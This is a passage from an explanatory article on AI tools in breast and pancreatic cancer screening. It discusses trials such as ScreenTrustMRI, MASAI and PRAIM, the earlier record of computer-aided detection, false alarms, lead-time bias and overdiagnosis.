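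The mildest component of this composite outcome doesn't seem to account for most of the difference, which could have made the result misleading. Hall reports that interval cancers accounted for 19.4 of the total fall of 21.3 per 1,000, so the 15 mm limit, which the 2024 paper gives as 2 cm in its methods section, can have made little difference. Women usually notice an interval cancer themselves, as a lump, and these cancers tend to have a worse outlook than those found at screening.

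The rule for which cancers could count as delayed matters more. A quarter of the tumours that surgeons removed after the MRI scans measured 17 mm or more, and three had spread to the lymph nodes. If these had counted, the MRI group would probably have had well over three delayed cancers, so the team seems to have counted only cancers that came to light after the scan. This is reasonable, because the MRI group's cancers could hardly have been found sooner. But under this rule a 17 mm tumour counts as delayed if it is found at the next mammogram and not if it is found by MRI, even if the treatment is the same in both cases.

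An earlier diagnosis also does not guarantee a longer life. The fall in interval cancers is encouraging, but with 1,315 participants, the trial is far too small to detect a difference in deaths. A much larger study is needed to show whether the fall saves lives. The researchers told Karolinska that they need longer follow-up to find out whether fewer women die of breast cancer, and that the cost-effectiveness still has to be studied.

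### Why hidden cancers gather among high scorers

Without MRI, women with high scores had about nine times as many delayed cancer diagnoses as women with lower scores. The software clearly identified a group in which radiologists miss more cancers, but it could have done so without detecting the tumours themselves.

Suppose that 7 in 1,000 women have a breast tumour, regardless of breast density. Radiologists find 90% of the tumours in breasts that are easy to read, but only half in dense breasts, where white tissue covers much of the image. Among women whose mammograms are read as normal, 0.7 in 1,000 of those with easy-to-read breasts still have cancer, compared with 3.5 in 1,000 of those with dense breasts. Software that recognised only dense breasts, and could not detect tumours, would therefore still pick out a group with five times the rate of missed cancers.

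AISmartDensity is partly designed to flag women for the kind of breast they have, since one of its three models measures masking. For 16 of the 36 cancers found by MRI, the risk or masking score was higher than the cancer signs score, so the software flagged those women more for their kind of breast than for signs of a tumour. For the other 20, the cancer signs score was the highest. This is consistent with the software detecting the tumour, though a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast could also produce a high score.

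The test on old mammograms supports the same conclusion. When the team removed the 4% of examinations with the highest scores for cancer signs, the AUC of the combined score fell from 0.72 to 0.67, and the share of future cancers in the top 8% fell from 33% to 21%. The most suspicious-looking spots contributed a good deal, but the score still predicted cancer without them.

ScreenTrustMRI could answer this question better than any study of old images, because the MRI scans show exactly where each tumour was. The team could compare those locations with the marks the cancer signs model makes on the mammogram, as the Norwegian researchers did with cancers found years later. Neither the 2024 report nor the accounts of the *Lancet* paper include such a comparison.

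It is also unclear how many of the cancers were invisible. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that some mammograms show subtle suspicious findings in hindsight, and they plan to have radiologists reread all the examinations in the trial. They suggest that radiologists might find some of the cancers without an MRI scan by taking a second look at every high-scoring mammogram. Cancers found this way would have been visible but overlooked, and the software would be useful as a reminder to look again.

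### Who took part, and who ran the trial

Two thirds of the invited women declined. This does not bias the comparison between the two groups, because participants were randomly assigned after they agreed, but it limits how far the result applies to everyone else.

Women who accept an extra test may differ from those who refuse. Some may accept because a relative had breast cancer, for example, and 19% of those scanned reported such a relative. In the study of old mammograms, a cancer that would count as delayed followed about 18 in 1,000 high-scoring examinations, compared with a rate of 26 in 1,000 in the trial's comparison group. The volunteers may therefore have been at higher risk than high scorers in general, but the comparison group had only 17 delayed cancers, so the difference could also be due to chance.

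The effect on a whole screening programme would depend heavily on how many women accepted an MRI scan. Out of 10,000 women with a normal mammogram, about 760 would have a high score. Without MRI, the trial's rates imply roughly 20 delayed cancers among them and up to about 27, more than half the total, among the 9,240 women the software had not flagged. Scanning all 760 would prevent about 16 of these 47 delayed cancers, or a third. Scanning only a third of the 760 would prevent five or six.

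The Dutch trial compared all the women it invited for MRI, including those who declined, with women it did not invite. The interval cancer rate was 50% lower among the invited women and over 80% lower among those who had the scan. A health service that offered MRI to women selected by AI would get a result closer to the one for all invited women, unless most women accepted.

The people who ran ScreenTrustMRI also built the software. Strand, the senior author, was one of the two radiologists who read the MRI scans, and the 2024 paper describes a pending patent. That year, AuntMinnie's *AI increases breast MRI's cancer detection 4-fold* reported that the team was setting up a company to seek approval for the tool. Хусаинов (2026) writes in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* that two of the *Lancet* paper's authors co-founded a company that develops AI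 for breast imaging, and that Swedish cancer charities, the Stockholm region and the research centre MedTechLabs funded the trial.

These interests could hardly have changed the main result much, because pathologists confirmed the cancers and a woman can find a lump between screenings whatever a radiologist thinks of the software. However, everyone in the comparison group had received an invitation because of a high score, and this may have affected what they did next. Some may have examined their breasts more often or sought tests elsewhere, so a cancer that would otherwise have been found at the next screening could have become an interval cancer.

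A stronger reason for caution is that the trial took place in one hospital and used only Hologic mammography machines, the make on which the tool was trained. Several of the models described above worked less well on other machines. The software has no approval for clinical use.

### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

The other evidence from screening programmes concerns software that helps radiologists read mammograms. An earlier generation of this software, computer-aided detection (CAD), reached American clinics after the Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998. Engineers wrote the rules and chose the measurements that the program used to find and mark dense masses and clusters of bright specks. The radiologist read the mammogram, then looked at the marks and decided whether to revise the reading.

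The early studies resembled today's work on prediagnostic images. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, ran a CAD program on earlier mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. A panel of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms should have led to a recall, and the program had marked the cancer on 77% of them. In a 2001 study by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists at a community breast centre read 12,860 mammograms, first without the CAD marks and then with them. They found 41 cancers unaided and another 8 after seeing the marks, a gain of about 20%.

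The study design may explain part of that gain. Radiologists who know they will take a second look may read less carefully the first time, so some cancers attributed to the marks might have been caught in a normal reading.

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied ordinary practice using records of 222,135 women from 43 American facilities, seven of which began using CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but the cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. These changes amount to one more cancer detected and about 600 more false alarms per 20,000 mammograms.

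Film mammograms and inexperience with CAD might have explained the poor result. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). By then CAD was routine, and insurers paid extra for it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists who worked both ways missed more cancers when they used it. Constance Lehman, who led the study, later helped to develop Mirai.

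One likely reason is that the marks were nearly always wrong. If a program leaves two false marks on each examination and 4 in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist has to dismiss 500 false marks for every woman with cancer. Radiologists who do this all day learn to ignore the marks, including the correct ones. Others may come to treat an unmarked area as safe.

Deep-learning software makes far fewer false marks than CAD, so CAD's record doesn't mean that the newer software will fail too. But CAD also did well on old mammograms, and its disappointing results appeared only when researchers counted cancers and false alarms in routine care.

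### MASAI and the meaning of non-inferiority

MASAI, a Swedish trial, was the first randomised trial to measure how AI-supported reading affects interval cancers. It randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

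Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The main aim of MASAI was to show that AI-supported reading is not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin. Researchers use this non-inferiority design when the new method has another advantage, here less work for radiologists. They choose the margin before the trial starts and call the new method non-inferior if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it. MASAI met this criterion with an upper confidence limit of 1.18 for the ratio of interval cancer rates, so the margin must have allowed a rate at least 18% higher than with standard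 reading.

The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, including no change. AusDoc's headline presents a 12% cut, the middle of that range, as established. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the faster-growing types and 21% fewer large tumours in the AI group. These figures are more uncertain than the overall one because they are based on fewer cancers.

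The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. With a difference this small, a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.031), and epocrates gives a specificity of 98.5% for both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so it can rise without any fall in interval cancers. The published figures imply about 338 screen-detected cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76, but only about 11 fewer women had an interval cancer with AI. If the number of interval cancers had been 93 in both groups, the extra screen-detected cancers alone would have raised sensitivity to 78%, about two thirds of the gain.

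Only later screening rounds can show what would have happened to the other 65 or so. Some were probably slow-growing tumours that the next mammogram would have caught, and if so, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round.

MASAI provides little evidence about signs that radiologists cannot see, because a radiologist decided whether to recall each woman. When the software marked a cancer that nobody else had noticed, the radiologist still had to find the spot suspicious. Radiologists would usually have dismissed a mark on tissue that looked normal, as they did with the old CAD marks. The extra cancers in the AI group are therefore mostly ones that radiologists could see once the software had pointed them out.

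In ScreenTrustMRI, a high AI score led directly to an MRI, regardless of the radiologists' reading, so the trial could find cancers with no visible sign on the mammogram.

### PRAIM and routine use in Germany

CAD showed how much results can change once supervised trials end. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study in which radiologists at 12 German screening sites could choose whether to use AI. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 463,094 women and used the software for 260,739 of them. Vara, which made the software, employed some of the paper's authors. A later version was one of the three systems in the Swedish study of early signs.

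The software labelled the examinations it rated as clearly normal. It showed nothing for the rest unless the radiologist was about to pass as normal one that it rated as highly suspicious. It then displayed an alert with the suspicious area marked and a prompt to reconsider. The developers call this alert the safety net.

The table compares PRAIM with the other studies of reading aids. The MASAI detection rates are calculated from the trial's published sensitivity and interval cancer rates.

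| Study | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 (with software / without) | False alarms (with software / without) |
|---|---|---|
| CAD, Fenton and colleagues | 4.20 / 4.15 | Specificity 87.2% / 90.2% |
| CAD, Lehman and colleagues | 4.1 / 4.1 | Specificity 91.6% / 91.4% |
| MASAI | 6.4 / 5.0 | Specificity 98.5% / 98.5% |
| PRAIM | 6.7 / 5.7 | Recalls per 1,000: 37.4 / 38.3 |

Both newer studies found more cancers with software and no increase in false alarms, a combination that neither CAD study found. PRAIM's result is weaker evidence than MASAI's because PRAIM did not randomly assign women's mammograms to AI reading. Radiologists could see the software's label before they opened an examination, and they tended to use the AI viewer more for examinations labelled normal. The researchers used statistical weights to correct for this, but weighting can correct only for differences they measured.

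The safety net gives more direct evidence about what radiologists overlook. It appeared in 3,959 examinations and led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. For each of these cancers, a radiologist had been ready to call the mammogram normal but reconsidered after seeing the mark. The second reader might have caught some of them anyway. Most of the signs were presumably visible to the radiologists on a second look, since they agreed to recall the women.

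PRAIM's first report has no interval cancer figures, so it shows how many cancers the radiologists found and not how many they missed.

### Trials under way

The next large test of AI-supported reading is a £10 million trial in England that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its size could help answer the question that MASAI left open. If interval cancers occur at the rate of about 4 per 1,000 found in the Cambridge group's test of Mirai, 700,000 women would have some 2,700 of them. That would be enough to detect a 12% difference between two equal groups if the trial follows all the women until their next screening.

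*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored tomosynthesis examinations. If only the examinations that software rated as high-risk had gone to a second reader, radiologists' reading would have fallen by about 70% and 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers would have been missed. In a French study, software rereads mammograms that radiologists have classified as normal or benign, much like PRAIM's safety net.

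The University of California, San Francisco, is also testing the idea behind ScreenTrustMRI, using a different model called Mirai. It is recruiting women aged 40 to 89 without symptoms and offering MRI to those with a high Mirai score. The study will measure how many cancers the scans find, how large and aggressive they are, and how many women get a false alarm. Mirai has no separate masking score. If women with high Mirai scores also turn out to have many cancers that mammography missed, support for the Stockholm result will depend less on one team and one tool.

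## False alarms, lead time and overdiagnosis

In ScreenTrustMRI, radiologists found one cancer for every 15 MRI scans because hidden cancers were fairly common among women with high scores. Pancreatic cancer is so rare that even a good test would produce mostly false alarms when it flagged CT scans.

### How rarity changes what a flag is worth

REDMOD flagged 73% of the future cancers in its test set and cleared 81.3% of the people in its larger outside test. If a share p of a group will develop cancer, a test with these results has a positive predictive value of

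0.73p / (0.73p + 0.187(1 − p))

where 0.73p is the share of the group whom the test flags correctly and 0.187(1 − p) is the share whom it flags wrongly. REDMOD's test set contained 63 future cancers among 493 people. At these rates, the test flags 46 of the 63 and about 80 of the other 430, so about 36% of its flags are right.

Pancreatic cancer is much less common outside a study. Mayo Clinic's next trial recruits people with new diabetes, which a pancreatic tumour can cause. Earlier estimates put their three-year rate of pancreatic cancer at up to about 1%. *Risk of Pancreatic Cancer in Glycemically Defined New-Onset Diabetes* (2025), which followed 18,838 adults aged 50 or older, gives a rate of 0.62%. In the general population, there are 13.9 new cases per 100,000 people a year, or about 42 over three years, according to *Statistics at a Glance* from SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's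 cancer registry programme. The table applies the same test to 100,000 people from each group.

| Group | Cancers within three years | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as REDMOD's test set | 12,779 | 9,329 | 16,310 | 36% |
| New diabetes, at 1% | 1,000 | 730 | 18,513 | 3.8% |
| New diabetes, at 0.62% | 620 | 453 | 18,584 | 2.4% |
| General population | 42 | 31 | 18,692 | 0.17% |

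The number of false alarms barely changes over the last three rows because nearly everyone in those groups is free of cancer, while the number of correct flags falls from 730 to 31. In the general population, doctors would have to investigate about 600 people for each cancer the test flagged.

A flag still multiplies the odds of cancer by about four (73/18.7) in every group. For someone from the general population, it raises the three-year risk from 42 to about 166 in 100,000, which is still very low. Older people are at higher risk, and 90% of American cases occur at 55 or later. But even if the cancer were four times as common among the people scanned, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct.

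New diabetes also gives less warning than REDMOD's median lead time of 475 days would suggest. In the diabetes study, it appeared on average eight months before the cancer diagnosis, and 30.5% of the cancers were found within four months of its onset. Radiologists could probably see many of those tumours without help, so the software would find fewer additional cancers than the table implies.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for a flag. For one flag in ten to be correct at a rate of 0.62%, specificity would have to rise from 81.3% to about 96% with no loss of sensitivity. Another way is to scan only people already judged to be at higher risk. According to *Development of scoring models to predict early pancreatic cancer risk*, a score of 3 or more on the ENDPAC calculator has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 85% in people with new diabetes. Among 10,000 of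 them, 62 would have cancer, and ENDPAC would select 48 of these and about 1,490 others for a scan. REDMOD would then flag 35 of the 48 and about 280 of the others, so about one flag in nine would be correct. Together, the two steps would miss 27 of the 62 cancers.

This calculation assumes that the two tools make unrelated mistakes. ENDPAC uses the patient's age, and REDMOD may also respond to age, so people whom ENDPAC wrongly selects may be more likely than average to get a false alarm from REDMOD.

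### After a flag on a normal-looking pancreas

If REDMOD flags the scan of a 62-year-old woman with new diabetes and the radiologist sees nothing wrong, her risk of pancreatic cancer over the next three years is about 2.4%. There is no agreed procedure for such cases.

Her doctors cannot go straight to a biopsy because they would not know where to put the needle. They normally use ultrasound to guide it into a lump, but REDMOD flags the pancreas as a whole. A tumour 1 cm across is about 0.5 ml and a pancreas about 70 ml, so a sample from a random point would hit the tumour less than 1% of the time. A benign result would therefore do almost nothing to rule out cancer.

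Random samples could also turn up harmless lesions. The *Final Recommendation Statement* (2019) from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care, cites two studies of pancreases removed for reasons other than pancreatic cancer. In one study 26% of the pancreases, and in the other 54%, contained pancreatic intraepithelial neoplasia, tiny precursor lesions that mostly never become cancer.

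The doctors could wait a few months and repeat the CT scan, but this would expose the woman to more X-rays and give a fast-growing tumour time to spread. A second flag would add little information, since REDMOD gave the same result on repeat scans 90–92% of the time. The second scan would help only if a radiologist could then see a lesion. If no lesion appeared, the woman could stay flagged for years.

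MRI uses no X-rays, and guidelines for people with an inherited risk already recommend it. Hunsaker and colleagues write that MRI of the ducts and endoscopic ultrasound both detect small pancreatic lesions better than CT. But MRI often shows small cysts unrelated to the flag, and doctors may feel obliged to follow those too. If the MRI is normal, the woman's risk falls by an unknown amount, because nobody has measured how often MRI finds the cancers that REDMOD flags.

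For an endoscopic ultrasound, a doctor passes a probe down the throat to the stomach and scans the pancreas from close by, usually with the patient sedated. In one screening study that USPSTF reviewed, 25.5% of 216 people had mild pain afterwards and 6% had a problem related to the anaesthetic. If doctors gave this test to everyone REDMOD flagged among 10,000 people with new diabetes, about 1,900 people would have it and about 115 would have an anaesthetic problem, to find at most 45 cancers.

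A doubtful finding adds to the harm because it can lead to unnecessary surgery. The USPSTF counted 57 people who had pancreatic surgery after screening, most of them at high familial risk. Only 14 had pancreatic cancer, while 38 had precursor lesions and 5 had other conditions. In a study of more than 21,000 operations to remove all or part of the pancreas, 3.7% of patients died within 30 days. Surgeons can't easily avoid unnecessary operations, because the criteria for one common type of precursor lesion correctly classified only 14.8% of the patients whose lesions were not dangerous.

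The flag can also cause worry. Most of the 271 people in two studies of pancreatic screening reported normal levels of distress, but they came from high-risk groups and had chosen to be screened. Their reactions may not apply to the woman in this example, who had a scan and learned that a computer had found something no doctor can see. In breast screening, false alarms cause distress and make women less likely to attend later rounds, as Martiniussen and colleagues note in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening*.

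### The American recommendation against screening

The USPSTF recommends against screening adults without symptoms for pancreatic cancer (grade D). It first did so in 2004 and reaffirmed the grade in 2019. It had found no studies of how accurate CT, MRI or endoscopic ultrasound are in screening for this cancer, and no evidence that screening reduces deaths. It judged the benefit to be small at most and the harm at least moderate.

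The recommendation does not apply to people with certain inherited syndromes or a strong family history, but it does cover people with new diabetes, whom the panel counts as part of the general population. The panel suggested that studies of screening people with new diabetes might be warranted if screening first proved beneficial in people with an inherited risk.

Liu (2026) argues in *Is It Time to Rethink Pancreatic Cancer Screening for High-Risk Patients?* that the D grade discourages doctors from discussing surveillance and restricts insurance cover. Liu points out that such grades can change. The panel raised prostate cancer screening from a D in 2012 to a C for men aged 55 to 69 in 2018, after a large European trial had shown fewer deaths. For people with new diabetes, though, Liu wants trial results before the panel changes the grade.

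Hospitals could also run REDMOD on CT scans ordered for other reasons, as the hospital in Ningbo does with PANDA, so nobody would need an extra scan to get a score. But the people flagged would face the same follow-up tests, and the positive predictive value would probably be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

### Longer survival without longer life

Doctors often report how long patients survive after diagnosis. Finding a cancer earlier lengthens that time even if treatment does nothing, an effect called lead-time bias. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70. If doctors diagnose it at 68, he survives two years. If a model's flag leads them to diagnose it at 65 and the treatment doesn't work, he still dies at 70 but survives five years. He counts as a five-year survivor only because he was diagnosed three years earlier.

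Length bias arises because screening is more likely to find slow-growing cancers. Suppose that 100 slow and 100 fast cancers become detectable each year, and that the slow ones stay detectable for four years before causing symptoms and the fast ones for six months. On any given day, 400 slow cancers and 50 fast ones are detectable, so a single round of screening finds eight slow cancers for every fast one. If 70% of patients with slow cancers and 10% of those with fast ones live five years whatever doctors do, five-year survival is 63% for the cancers found by screening and 40% for all cancers.

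AISmartDensity showed this tendency on old mammograms, where it flagged a larger share of future low-grade cancers than of high-grade ones.

Both biases affect the figures that supporters of pancreatic surveillance quote. Liu cites a five-year survival of 73.3% among patients whose cancers were diagnosed during surveillance for inherited risk, compared with 9% among patients in general. Median survival was 9.8 years, compared with 1.5. A lead time of two or three years could not explain a gap of more than eight years, so earlier treatment may well have helped. But surveillance also tends to catch slower-growing cancers, and people who attend a specialist clinic every year may be healthier than other patients.

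A randomised trial avoids both biases if it compares deaths from the cancer between everyone offered the test and everyone not offered it, counting from the day of randomisation. Nobody has run such a trial of an AI score for any of the cancers discussed here.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, either because it is not progressing or because the patient would die of another illness first. According to *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening*, it requires that some cancers grow slowly or not at all, that a test can detect them, and that the people tested have a substantial risk of dying from something else.

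The earlier a test finds a cancer, the more likely the patient is to die of something else before doctors would otherwise have found it. If the people screened have a 3% chance each year of dying from other causes, about 6% of those diagnosed two years early will die of other causes in that time, compared with about 17% of those diagnosed six years early. Software that detects cancer six years ahead would therefore cause more overdiagnosis than software that detects it two years ahead, even if every flag were correct.

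After a false alarm, further tests show that the person has no cancer. An overdiagnosed patient does have cancer, which a pathologist confirms, and usually goes through treatment that cannot help. Accuracy studies count such a case as a true positive, so overdiagnosis raises a test's sensitivity and positive predictive value.

Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed. Researchers estimate the number by comparing how many cancers are diagnosed in screened and unscreened groups over many years. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so the screened group has more diagnosed cancers at first. The unscreened group should then catch up, and any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis.

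Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening vary widely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives a range from about 10% to more than 50%. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*, reports an American estimate of about 15% of screen-detected cancers, and AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports one of 3.7%. The estimates differ partly because some count in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and others don't.

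### The extra cancers in MASAI

The best evidence on which additional cancers screening finds with AI comes from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). It classifies the cancers that radiologists found at screening in MASAI, in two groups of about 53,000 women each. Higher-grade cancers usually grow faster. The table omits a few cancers that had no grade or were rarer in situ types, so the grade rows do not add up to the totals.

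| Cancers found at screening | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, all | 270 | 217 | +53 |
| Invasive, grade I | 100 | 67 | +33 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 | +10 |
| Invasive, grade III | 35 | 29 | +6 |
| In situ, all | 68 | 45 | +23 |
| Ductal in situ, grade I | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ductal in situ, grade II | 29 | 20 | +9 |
| Ductal in situ, grade III | 32 | 20 | +12 |

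Hernström and colleagues stress that AI did not increase the detection of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most often blamed for overdiagnosis. This is reassuring, although each group had only three such cases. They also found 16 aggressive triple-negative cancers with AI and 6 without it, and conclude that the extra cancers were clinically relevant.

But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I. Grade I cancers grow slowly, and some, especially in older women, might never have caused symptoms. The increase in grade III invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

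Including the interval cancers that Gommers and colleagues later reported, the AI group had about 65 more cancers than the other group, of which 39 were invasive and 26 in situ. The in situ excess did not shrink between screenings, since the AI group had about seven in situ interval cancers and the other group about four. That is unsurprising, because in situ cancers rarely form a lump and are usually found by mammogram.

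If none of the 65 extra cancers would ever have caused trouble, AI would have added about 1.2 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women screened. Allowing for chance alone, the true excess could be anywhere from about 10 to 120 cancers.

The number of large tumours is a better guide to benefit, because finding more small cancers helps only if fewer grow large. Among cancers found at screening and interval cancers combined, the AI group had 82 invasive tumours that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced, and the other group had 96. The difference favours AI but could easily be due to chance.

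The mix of cancers found may depend on how radiologists use the software. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a program read the mammograms independently alongside two radiologists. The extra cancers it found were mainly of a type resembling luminal A, which tends to grow slowly, and more women were recalled. The software missed four triple-negative cancers that the radiologists found.

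### The case for an early flag

Overdiagnosis is less of a concern for invasive pancreatic cancer than for breast cancer, because most invasive pancreatic cancers kill the patient and few can be harmless. SEER reports 13.9 new cases of pancreatic cancer and 11.3 deaths from it per 100,000 people each year. For breast cancer in women, it cites American Cancer Society estimates of 321,910 new cases and 42,140 deaths in 2026. The main harms of flagging pancreatic cancer early would be false alarms and the removal of precursor lesions.

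The possible gain is large. SEER gives survival by stage at diagnosis.

| Stage at diagnosis | Share of patients | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the pancreas | 15% | 43.6% |
| Spread to nearby lymph nodes | 28% | 17.0% |
| Spread to distant organs | 51% | 3.4% |

Suppose that for 15 of every 100 patients, doctors found the cancer while it was still confined to the pancreas instead of after it had spread to distant organs. If those 15 did as well as today's patients with confined tumours, whose five-year survival is 43.6%, about six more of the 100 would be alive after five years. Five-year survival across all stages is now about 14%, so this would be a big improvement. Six is an upper estimate, though, because lead time and length bias inflate the 43.6%.

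Better drugs could strengthen or weaken the case for early detection. Liu argues that they strengthen it, citing a trial in which daraxonrasib roughly doubled median survival in patients with previously treated metastatic pancreatic cancer, from 6.7 to 13.2 months. That argument holds if the drugs work even better on small tumours, but if they mainly help patients with advanced disease, finding the cancer early will be less of an advantage.

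Doctors could use a flag to decide who to monitor more closely, as they already do with family history and genes, without going straight to an invasive test. Hunsaker and colleagues give rates of about 1.56% in people with a strong family history and up to 7.3% in carriers of CDKN2A mutations. A flag raises the three-year risk of someone with new diabetes to about 2.4%, which is within that range. If yearly MRI or endoscopic ultrasound is reasonable for people with a strong family history, it seems reasonable for someone whose flag indicates a similar risk. However, no randomised trial has yet shown that this surveillance saves lives in either group.

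The Early Detection Initiative trial is testing whether scanning people with new diabetes and a high ENDPAC score finds pancreatic cancer at an earlier stage. Liu writes that its results should determine how doctors image this group. To show a benefit, the trial would need to find fewer late-stage cancers among the people it scans than among those it doesn't, as well as more early ones, because lead time and overdiagnosis can each increase the number of early cancers on their own.
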